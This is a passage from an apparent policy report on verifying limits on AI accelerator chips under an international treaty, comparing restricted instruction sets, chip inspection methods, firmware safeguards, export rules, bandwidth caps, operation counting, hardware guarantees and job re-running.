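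Software cannot switch on a circuit that the manufacturer never built. Programmers have to do the job with the circuits the chip has, which slows every run. Peercy and colleagues could work around missing division on early graphics hardware, but it took extra drawing passes each time. The slowdown can be small, however, as with emulated double-precision matrix products on the GB300.

Switching a function off can also work for years. The 170HX presumably contains the A100's double-precision circuits, yet more than three years after its release, Xing knew of no way to restore their speed. Manufacturers can disable parts of a chip permanently, for example by burning out tiny fuses in the factory. How well the limit holds then depends on whether anyone can reverse or bypass the change.

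A verifier cannot determine from speed tests alone whether a circuit is missing or switched off. On the published version of the 32-bit test, the 170HX looked slower than almost any GPU since 2007, but it ran 16 times faster with different instructions. The verifier would need evidence about the silicon itself, and inspecting the chip is much harder than running a test.

Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer switching functions off, because it lets them sell an existing design to a new market, as Nvidia did with the 170HX, without paying to develop a specialised chip. If governments asked for chips that could not do certain work, they might get ordinary GPUs with some functions disabled. A treaty that relied on the circuits being absent would have to require a separate design.

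### Why miners are a poor model for states

The miners who bypassed Nvidia's limiter faced no inspections. They could choose their own drivers and discuss the results in public. Under a treaty, inspectors could check which software a data centre's chips were running, and a state that had bypassed the limit would have to hide the bypass. A limit like Nvidia's might therefore last longer under a treaty than it did on the open market.

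But a state would have far more money than a mining software company. It could take chips apart in a laboratory, and it would continue even if the work never made a profit, whereas miners had little reason to defeat a limiter once mining became unprofitable. A state would also keep its success secret, so a verifier might never learn that it had defeated a limiter. The dates in the mining limiter table are known because NiceHash wanted customers for its software.

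Nvidia's aim was also much more modest than a treaty's. It wanted to make gaming cards less attractive to miners and was willing to sell them other cards, so slowing mining by a factor of 2 was enough. In the earlier example, delaying a state's secret frontier training run required a slowdown by a factor of 40.

Some limits may also have survived partly because few people wanted to remove them. Double precision is mainly useful for scientific computing, and few scientists would choose a mining card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The survival of the 170HX's double-precision limit is therefore weak evidence that a similar restriction would withstand a government determined to remove it.

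## Can an inspector confirm that a chip has only the declared instructions?

An inspector with full access to a chip's design files can confirm that the design has only the declared instructions. But no known nondestructive method can confirm that a finished chip with tens of billions of transistors matches that design. A verifier who relies on a restricted instruction set must therefore supervise the factory or take apart a sample of its chips, and neither gives complete certainty.

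### From the written list to the server

The restriction can fail at any step between the list of instructions and the machine in the data centre.

| Step | What could go wrong | What an inspector can check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The list omits an instruction or an option | Whether the list gives a meaning to every possible code | Anyone who has the list |
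| Circuit design | The circuits do more than the list says | A mathematical proof that the two agree | Engineers with the design files |
| Factory masks | Someone changes the layout before production | Whether the mask data match the approved layout | Inspectors whom the factory admits |
| Finished chip | The factory used different masks | Microscope images of a sample | Specialised laboratories |
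| Firmware | An update changes what the chip accepts | The code and its digital signature | Auditors with the source code |
| Installed machine | The owner swaps or adds chips | Seals, cameras and serial numbers | Inspectors on site |

### Proving that a design matches its list

Engineers describe a chip in a programming language for circuits. Software converts this description into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout, which is a drawing of every transistor and wire.

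Formal verification proves mathematically that a design obeys its specification for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried.

Consider an imaginary chip with three instructions, each of which has a two-bit code:

| Code | Declared meaning | What the circuits do |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Read weights | Read weights |
| 01 | Multiply | Multiply |
| 10 | Write result to host | Write result to host |
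| 11 | Nothing | Multiply and write result to host |

The designer connected the multiplier to the second bit and the writing circuit to the first. This saves a few gates and works for all three declared instructions, but the code 11 switches on both circuits, which gives the chip an unintended fourth instruction. A verification program would check the gates against the rule "write only if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0" and report that 11 breaks it.

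Real chips also store values, which can affect what an instruction does. Let *s* be everything stored in the chip, and let *v*(*s*) be the part that the specification describes. Suppose that instruction *i* takes the design from *s* to a new state *D*(*s*, *i*), and that the specification requires the result *S*(*v*(*s*), *i*). The program must then prove that

$$v(D(s,i))=S(v(s),i)$$

for every instruction code *i* and every state *s* that the chip can reach. Because *s* includes values that no program can see, the proof also rules out a secret switch in the design that changes what an instruction does.

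A short list makes this proof much easier. Twelve instructions form 144 ordered pairs in which one instruction could interfere with the next, and 1,000 form a million. Fast general-purpose processors also guess which way a branch will go and start work early, so the proof must show that they completely undo every wrong guess. A chip without branches makes no such guesses. Much of an accelerator is copies of one circuit, so an engineer could prove that one of the first TPU's 65,536 multipliers is correct, then check how they are connected.

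However, the proof covers only the inputs that the inspector includes. Factories usually use test circuits to find faulty chips. These circuits read and set a chip's internal memory through separate connections, so someone could use them to bypass the instruction list. The specification therefore has to cover them too.

### Why the factory matters

Other software can check that the gates and layout match the original description. This extends the proof to the file the factory uses to make its masks. But the proof doesn't cover a chip the factory makes from a different file.

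In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), security researcher Steffen Becker warns that someone at a factory could insert tiny changes into a chip's design shortly before production. He was referring to companies that outsource manufacturing, but under a treaty the factory might belong to the state that wants to cheat.

The best solution would be for the parties to supervise production together. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that advanced chips are difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively, but they doubt that this is politically feasible. Inspectors might learn trade secrets that give companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC part of their lead, and the companies' governments would see this as an economic and perhaps a military risk. A way to supervise production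 without revealing the secrets would remove this objection, but somebody would have to develop it first.

### Comparing chips with their layouts

Without access to the factory, the inspector has to examine finished chips. Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. These names once gave the size of the smallest features, but are now mostly marketing labels.

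The researchers couldn't add circuits to existing chips. Instead, Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made small changes to the design files so that the two no longer matched. The others then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The researchers first used chemicals and polishing to expose the lowest layers of each chip, which contain the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that carry out logical operations. They then took several thousand electron microscope images, aligned them with the layout, and used software to compare the two cell by cell.

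Ruhr University Bochum reports that the software found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change in the three older generations and missed three subtle ones at 28 nanometres. It raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one for every 3,000 cells.

This result is impressive for chips of that size, but a modern accelerator would be much harder to check. At the same rate, a hypothetical chip with 2 billion standard cells would produce about 670,000 false alarms. If each took one minute to check, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to get through them.

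Smaller features are also harder to inspect. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and machine learning to improve detection. However, Google's first TPU was already a 28-nanometre chip, and the accelerators a treaty would cover are several generations newer.

The method also depends on differences being visible in an image. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, note that people can manipulate hardware below the transistor level. For example, a factory could change the trace elements in the silicon that determine how a transistor behaves, without moving a wire. Because the microscope shows only the surface, the laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which leaves it unusable.

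### X-ray images

X-rays pass through the whole chip, so they could in principle show its circuits without destroying it. No lens can focus them finely enough to show the smallest features, so researchers use a method called ptychography, which Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) describes. The researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the next, and record how the sample scatters the beam at each step. A computer combines these patterns into an image. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

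Levi and Aeppli claimed that no malicious circuit could hide from laminography, a version of this method they had helped to develop (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). Their team had demonstrated it on a 16-nanometre chip (Woo, *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging*, 2020). They polished the silicon to a thickness of 20 micrometres and tilted it in the beam, which let them examine any part of the chip without cutting it up. The image could show details of about 19 nanometres. But after a 30-hour scan of a wide area, they needed another 60 hours to image a block just 40 by 40 micrometres and 4 deep.

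Several of the same researchers later reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough for the transistors of a 7-nanometre chip. They imaged only a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across, which they had cut out with an ion beam, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours, and an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour.

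The last column of the table shows how long one machine would need for a large accelerator of 800 square millimetres if it worked at the same rate per unit area.

| Method | Resolution | Area imaged | Time | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, as demonstrated | 19 nm | 40 × 40 μm | 60 hours | 3,400 years |
| Laminography, the team's forecast | 50 nm | 300 × 300 μm | 3 hours | 3 years |
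| Ptychography on a cut-out piece | 4 nm | Under 5 × 5 μm | 40 hours | Over 140,000 years |
| The same with the upgraded source, in theory | 4 nm | Under 5 × 5 μm | 1 hour | Over 3,600 years |

Three years of imaging on one machine might be feasible, but at a resolution of 50 nanometres the image would show the larger wires and not the transistors. The inspector could save time by imaging only the control circuits, which took up 2% of the first TPU, but a cheater would expect this and hide the circuits for undeclared instructions elsewhere on the chip.

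Taking these images also requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays and fills a large building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial laboratory machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is far too coarse to show modern transistors.

Levi and Aeppli's claim was therefore too optimistic, at least for now. In a more recent paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips et al., 2025), they and their co-authors acknowledge that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. The team is trying to speed them up by using the fact that factories build chips in flat layers, which makes their structure more predictable in some directions than in others.

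### Testing from the outside

It would be much cheaper to leave the chip intact, send it every possible instruction and see how it responds. A single success would prove that a forbidden instruction exists, but this kind of test can't prove that there are none.

An outside tester can't try every possible instruction. An instruction for the first TPU can be 12 bytes long, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of bits. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take 2.5 trillion years. Even then, the tester could miss a hidden instruction, because an instruction's effect may depend on what came before it. For example, a designer could make the chip ignore a hidden instruction until it receives a secret 128-bit number, or until it has run for a year. The formal proof described above covers such cases because it uses the circuit design, which the tester doesn't have.

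Harack and colleagues describe this as a general problem with negative claims. To show that something is not happening, the inspector often has to check every way it could happen.

Undocumented instructions are common enough to be a practical concern for inspectors. In 2017, the security researcher Christopher Domas published a program that searches Intel-compatible processors for such instructions, and it found them on processors from several manufacturers. The program could not try every possible instruction because instructions can be up to 15 bytes long. Instead, it measured how many bytes the processor read for each instruction it tried and skipped combinations that were unlikely to reveal anything new.

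Such instructions need not be malicious, since they may be leftovers, test features or accidents like the code 11 above. A search of this kind is a sensible first check on a restricted chip because it could catch a careless manufacturer, but a state that deliberately hid an instruction would make sure the search missed it.

Speed tests have a similar weakness, as Nvidia's mining card showed, because they can't distinguish a missing circuit from a disabled one.

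### Firmware and the installed machine

The instructions a chip accepts can change after it is sold, because manufacturers can update its firmware, the low-level software that controls its basic functions. Many processors also use a small internal program, called microcode, to carry out their more complicated instructions, and manufacturers can update that too. In 2014, for example, Intel found a fault in a group of instructions that help programs share memory, and issued a microcode update that switched them off.

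An update that removes instructions isn't a problem for a verifier, but updates could also add instructions. The usual protection is a digital signature. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on the flexible guarantees mentioned earlier, describes two common safeguards. Secure Boot makes a device run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection makes it refuse firmware whose version number is lower than one stored in its secure memory, so the owner can't reinstall a faulty older version.

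Neither protects completely. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the replacement can pass the check. Software flaws can have the same effect. In 2025, Google researchers showed that several generations of AMD processors would accept microcode that AMD had not signed. As a demonstration, they made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. A valid signature also gives no assurance if the manufacturer is helping the cheater.

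The verifier could use remote attestation to check which firmware the chip is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits. As Harack and colleagues point out, this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware that holds the key. The verifier can't assume that, because the chip's hardware is itself in doubt.

A restricted chip could avoid much of this problem by having no microcode and keeping any firmware in memory that nobody can rewrite. The inspector could then include the firmware in the formal proof. But the manufacturer could never correct a mistake, as with a hard-wired model.

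Finally, the verifier must check that the chips in the data centre are the ones that inspectors approved. Harack and colleagues suggest installing the hardware while inspectors watch, then monitoring it with cameras and other sensors. Every few seconds, the verifier can also send each device a coded challenge that only a device with the right key can answer. This leaves the owner little time to remove and alter a device, but a copy of the key would defeat the check.

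Ansari argues that such measures need to make tampering evident, not impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies this standard when its inspectors seal nuclear material. A seal doesn't stop a determined state, but if it's broken, the other parties know something is wrong. But a seal protects only what was inside when the inspector attached it, so it doesn't help if a chip was wrong from the start.

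### Testing a sample

Because the most thorough examination destroys the chip, a verifier can examine only some of them. If altered chips make up a share *p* of a large fleet and the inspector picks *n* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to reach 95%. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, the larger sample would cost $90 million, excluding laboratory work.

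This assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% becomes 78%. The inspector must also choose the sample, since an owner who chose it would leave out the altered chips.

Whether 26% is good enough depends on how many altered chips the cheater needs. In a fleet of 100,000, 0.1% is 100 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time but plenty for fine-tuning. The mathematics fine-tuning described earlier would take about four hours on 100 unrestricted GPUs.

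Harack and colleagues similarly think that random inspection might limit cheating considerably if the cheater has to modify a wide range of hardware. They consider inspection of finished chips useless as a defence if a single modified chip is enough, for example to steal data from a secure group of chips. They also say that no method can prove that two chips are identical, so a verifier who finds no modified chips in a sample can infer only what is likely to be true of the rest.

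If the alteration is in the masks, every chip made with them would have it, so examining one chip would be enough, provided that the laboratory could find the change. But a careful cheater would make most chips with the approved masks and a few with a second, altered set.

### Simple processors for warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers have faced the same problem with much simpler electronics. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. They can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and displays only whether the warhead passed.

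The warhead's owner and the inspector must both trust this device. The owner worries that it might leak secrets, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch might make it approve a fake. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that about thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Most earlier prototypes had complex processors or software, and one ran Windows XP.

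Kütt and Glaser instead built a prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors. They connected it to a standard radiation detector and wrote about 4,000 bytes of software. The computer counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and compares the totals with those from a reference object.

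The test used a sample of radioactive cobalt as the reference and the same cobalt with a weak caesium source nearby as the fake. Measuring each 150 times clearly separated the two. The method was not tested on a warhead.

They give two main reasons why rivals could trust such an old processor. It is so limited that hiding a useful extra function in it would be extremely difficult, and its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined.

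The 6502 is also exceptionally well understood. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit, and built a working copy from separate transistors. The manufacturer defined 151 of the 256 possible one-byte codes, but programmers found that many of the others act as undocumented instructions, often performing two documented operations at once. Because the circuit is public, anyone can trace these effects to the wiring.

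Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to check individual processors, for example with X-ray microscopes. The 6502's features measure about 8 micrometres, so even the commercial machines mentioned above can resolve them. This check would matter because manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a new chip could pass for an old one.

Others have tried to avoid digital electronics. Philippe and d’Errico designed sensors whose material itself produces trustworthy data, and *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an information barrier that uses analog circuits.

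### From 4,237 transistors to 80 billion

Most of this reasoning does not apply to AI accelerators. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. An accelerator also can't be too weak to hide anything, because its owner wants it for its computing power. The 6502, by contrast, would need more than nine days to produce one token from an 8-billion-weight model if it took 100 clock cycles per multiplication. The age of the design would not help either, because engineers would develop a restricted accelerator after states had begun discussing the treaty, when every state would have a motive to tamper with it.

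A small, simple chip could instead monitor what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source processor for this purpose, but it would not confirm the accelerator's instruction set.

States could also make the accelerators themselves easier to inspect by using an older manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues expect such chips to be slower. The first TPU, made with an older process, could perform about 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly a twentieth of the H100's rate. The owner would therefore need about 20 such chips, and much more electricity, to match one H100 on permitted work. Even with chips of the first TPU's manufacturing generation, Puschner's team missed three changes.

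An alteration is also harder to find when the feature it restores needs little circuitry. The Paul Scherrer Institute says that advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a processor as complex as the 6502 would fit into a square 6.5 micrometres wide, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. With some memory and a few connections to the matrix units, it could restore the chip's branches and loops. Restoring fast double-precision arithmetic would take thousands of much larger circuits, which could show up even in a coarse image. An inspector therefore has a much better chance of confirming that a chip lacks a large block of arithmetic than that it lacks control flow.

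## How do instruction limits compare with other limits on chips?

Governments already limit AI chips by speed and by customer, but not by instruction set. Researchers have proposed further limits on how chips communicate, how much they compute and which jobs they run. Most of these proposals would leave the chips fully programmable, so manufacturers could keep selling one flexible design.

### Speed limits in American export rules

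The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022. A year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it replaced its definition of a restricted chip with two simpler paragraphs. They rely on a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second}\times\text{bits per number}$$

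The score includes a factor of 2 because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its score is the same for both. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and so do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

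The formula measures only how fast a chip can multiply and add. A GPU and a chip without branches get the same score if their matrix units are equally fast, so a manufacturer that removed control flow would still need the licence.

A speed threshold also separates uses only indirectly. Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,400, yet its fast memory makes it better value than the H800 for generating text. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since begun to take memory into account. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse sales of these chips to China, but since January 2026 they have decided case by case.

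Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and other specifications, and may test a sample that it chooses itself. This is the closest existing practice to inspecting a restricted chip. But a speed test can miss capacity that the manufacturer disabled and the owner might restore, as Nvidia's mining card showed.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent computing abroad instead of buying chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The total includes the scores of all the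 chips, even those in linked data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which agrees with the formula.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the bureau wants to hinder such companies from training advanced models on American chips. However, the threshold counts capacity, so 800 H100s exceed it whether they train a new model or run a chatbot. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. Many of these systems are also neural networks, so the chip's instructions would not reveal whether the exemption applies, and officials would have to judge that by what the customer does.

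### Exemptions for chips with built-in limits

In the October 2023 rule, BIS also asked the public for technical ways to exempt chips from the licence requirement. It wanted to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models. Ansari describes one resulting proposal, which would limit a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than a gigabyte per second.

Kulp and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research institute, responded with two mechanisms, which Ansari also describes. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence, and its performance drops to 1% when the licence expires, a slowdown factor of 100 for every task. The other mechanism, called a fixed set, lets a chip exchange data quickly only with selected chips in the same group. The H100 already has fast links within a group, but it doesn't enforce a limit on links outside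 the group.

Offline licensing could arrive much sooner than a new kind of chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) presents a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. The paper estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. This version has the weakness described earlier for all limits in firmware.

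A manufacturer could also offer a restricted instruction set in return for an exemption from export restrictions. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. Manufacturers now lack a commercial reason to remove control flow, and such a policy would give them one. But the conditions for selling H200s to China concern supply, customers, security and testing, and do not reward built-in limits like these.

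### What draft treaties would limit

Besides the limit on numerical precision mentioned earlier, Article VII of the draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency limit the links between chips, their operations per second and their memory bandwidth "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". The agency could combine these limits with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If these measures left too much doubt, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft does not mention instruction sets, but its list of limits is open-ended, so the agency could restrict them too.

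Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed in July 2026, seven include on-site inspectors and five limit bandwidth. Only two limit operation rates or precision, and Scher is an author of both. The review has no category for instruction limits, even though one of the eight proposals is the report in which Scher and Thiergart discuss inference-only chips. The review's categories are broad, and that report alone contains up to a hundred measures, so the missing category suggests that instruction limits are a minor idea in this field, not that nobody has considered them.

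### Bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap relies on ordinary training needing heavy traffic between chips. A finished model needs much less outside communication, because it only receives questions and sends back text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. They think this setup would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors could check it by examining the equipment, without seeing any code.

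Suppose each of the 128 chips does 400 trillion operations per second and they share an outside link of 10 megabytes per second. At four bytes per token, the link can carry 2.5 million tokens per second, which is plenty for inference. In the earlier example, one such chip took 105 seconds to do a training step for a model with 7 billion weights, so 128 chips need about 0.8 seconds. But sending 14 gigabytes of weight changes to another group takes 1,400 seconds, so training across several groups in the usual way would be about 1,700 times slower.

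The developer can avoid most of this delay by letting each group train alone for many steps before exchanging anything. The slowdown factor falls to 4.4 with 500 steps between exchanges and to 1.3 with 5,000, although the model may learn less from each step. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. He adds that nobody has published an analysis of which cap would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing. Forward-only training, which exchanges only scores, would fit under almost any cap.

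Each group can also train a model by itself. At the speed above, 128 chips would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the amount above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The cap would hardly affect fine-tuning, which takes far less computation, but a strict cap is a much greater obstacle to conventional frontier training than any instruction-set restriction on backpropagation.

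### Counting operations

Other proposals limit how much a chip computes, whatever it is computing. A regulator issues a licence for a set number of operations, and a circuit on the chip counts them down. When none are left, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another licence.

Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits scattered across the chip. Each circuit would check the digital signature on new licences, keep its own count and block an essential part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A cheater could not unlock the chip by disabling just one circuit.

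The H100 already has counters that record its operations and data traffic. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheater. He cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms suitable for governance. He also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take 4 more years for enough chips to have the feature.

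The regulator cannot tell from a count of operations whether they were for training or inference. It could still refuse to give any owner enough operations for a frontier training run, but this would also limit how many people the owner could serve with a finished model.

### A second processor that checks the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the flexible guarantees mentioned earlier, or flexHEG, would work. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could check, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations, and report only whether the owner had complied. If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, the system would erase the secret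 keys and could also disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version called the Interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. This position matters because each accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, and only the data moving between them reveals the larger job. The Interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only a fixed set of approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% as much computing as the chip can do, and that encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%.

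A verifier who relies on a restricted instruction set has to trust the accelerator's circuits. The Interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the verifier has less need to understand or trust those circuits. FlexHEG avoids part of this problem by moving the checks to a simpler processor whose design everyone can examine. However, the verifier must then trust the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best current enclosures.

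They also estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. A restricted accelerator would face a similar delay, since it also requires new chips. But engineers could add some versions of flexHEG to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such version in less than two years.

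### Classifying jobs and running them again

A verifier could instead try to recognise forbidden jobs from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the owners of the computers involved were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against evasion.

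A classifier that is 95% accurate also produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of them forbidden, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use to be difficult against a state, but they think temporary access to the code would help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples.

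Re-running gives much stronger evidence about jobs that the owner has declared. For a training run, it works roughly as follows:

1. The chip regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records a fingerprint of each snapshot, which the owner can't change later.
2. The owner declares the program and data that led from each snapshot to the next.
3. The verifier picks some of these stretches at random and repeats them on other computers.
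4. If the results match the next snapshot, the verifier accepts that the declared job used the declared amount of chip time.

If an owner has falsified 1% of all stretches, re-running 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching the owner, by the sampling formula given earlier. The verifier then adds up the chip time used by the accepted jobs and checks whether the remaining time would be enough for a violation.

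Re-running requires computers that both sides trust, because the weights and training data are valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Re-running also covers only the chips and snapshots the owner has declared, so the verifier still needs another way to find undeclared chips.

### Would a restricted chip make these checks easier?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Petrie and Aarne come closest, describing four ways a guarantee processor could check a job. It could keep detailed logs for auditors, scan ordinary programs automatically, compare a job with a description the developer has declared, or let developers use the accelerator only through a limited set of software commands. Petrie and Aarne argue that the last option could make it impossible to request a forbidden job, or at least make the rules much simpler to check.

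A short instruction set could have a similar effect in hardware, but Petrie and Aarne do not consider this or measure how much less checking the limited commands would require. The possible benefits below are therefore inferences from how the chips work.

Coarse instructions would shorten the logs. If a chip does 400 trillion operations per second and each instruction multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, each instruction contains 137 billion operations and the chip needs about 2,900 instructions per second. At 32 bytes per entry, the log grows by about 8 gigabytes a day. If a GPU running at the same speed recorded every sixteen-by-sixteen multiplication in its matrix units, it would have to write about 1.6 terabytes per second, about half of an H100's memory bandwidth.

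That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a GPU could also keep a short log by recording each kernel it starts instead of each small multiplication. But the verifier would also need the kernel's code, and might have to run it to learn what it did with particular data. On a chip like the first TPU, the host sends every instruction along the path that an Interlock would monitor, so the log would contain the whole program.

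Counting operations would also be simpler, because the counter could calculate the total from the matrix sizes in each instruction instead of monitoring thousands of arithmetic circuits.

Fixed scheduling would help a verifier check a computation by re-running it, because it makes results repeatable. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. On a GPU, the order can vary from run to run, so two honest runs may differ slightly. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, which a cheater might exploit. A chip that follows a fixed schedule, such as Groq's, adds the numbers in the same order every time, so the verifier can demand an exact match. Programmers can also fix the order on a GPU, but this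 usually makes the computation slower.

A restricted chip might make workload classification harder. Ansari mentions one signal for classifying workloads, the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions, which is high for AI. If programmers had to write everything as matrix multiplication, other workloads would have a high share too. Restricting instructions would not help enforce bandwidth caps, since inspectors check those outside the chip.

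All these benefits depend on the chip doing only what its instructions specify, so the verifier would still need evidence about the silicon. Re-running would still require the owner's weights and data.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the measures against the four boundaries described at the start. The judgements about boundaries are inferred from the evidence in this and earlier sections. The maturity ratings for bandwidth caps and the rows below them follow Ansari, where the closest category to re-running is proof of training.

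| Measure | AI or other computing | Inference or training | Approved or other models | Civilian or military use | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted instruction set | Slows irregular programs, not matrix products | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Similar chips exist, but none built for verification | New chip design, less flexibility |
| Hard-wired model | Strong | Strong | Strong if the chip allows no adapters | No effect | One small model on a chip | New chips for each model |
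| Export limit on speed | No effect | Slows both | No effect | Depends on the buyer | In force | Lost sales |
| Precision limit | Slows some scientific programs | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Proposed for treaties | Slower scientific work |
| Bandwidth cap | Slows large jobs of both kinds | Strong against ordinary large-scale training | No effect | No effect | Near-term for data-centre equipment, speculative for chips | Each model must fit in one group |
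| Operation counting | No effect | Limits the amount of both | No effect | No effect | Needs research | Under 1% of the chip, plus licensing |
| FlexHEG | Possible | Possible | Possible | Indirect | Needs research | Designers aim for 1–2% in typical cases |
| Workload classification | Useful if owners cooperate | Useful if owners cooperate | No effect | No effect | Usable if owners cooperate | Low, since providers already collect most of the data |
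| Re-running | Strong for declared jobs | Strong for declared jobs | Strong for declared jobs | No effect | Needs research | Extra computing, trusted computers |

A FlexHEG guarantee processor could indirectly limit military use by allowing a model to run only on particular chips in known civilian data centres, but it could not detect how people used the model's answers.

### Ordinary processors with matrix instructions

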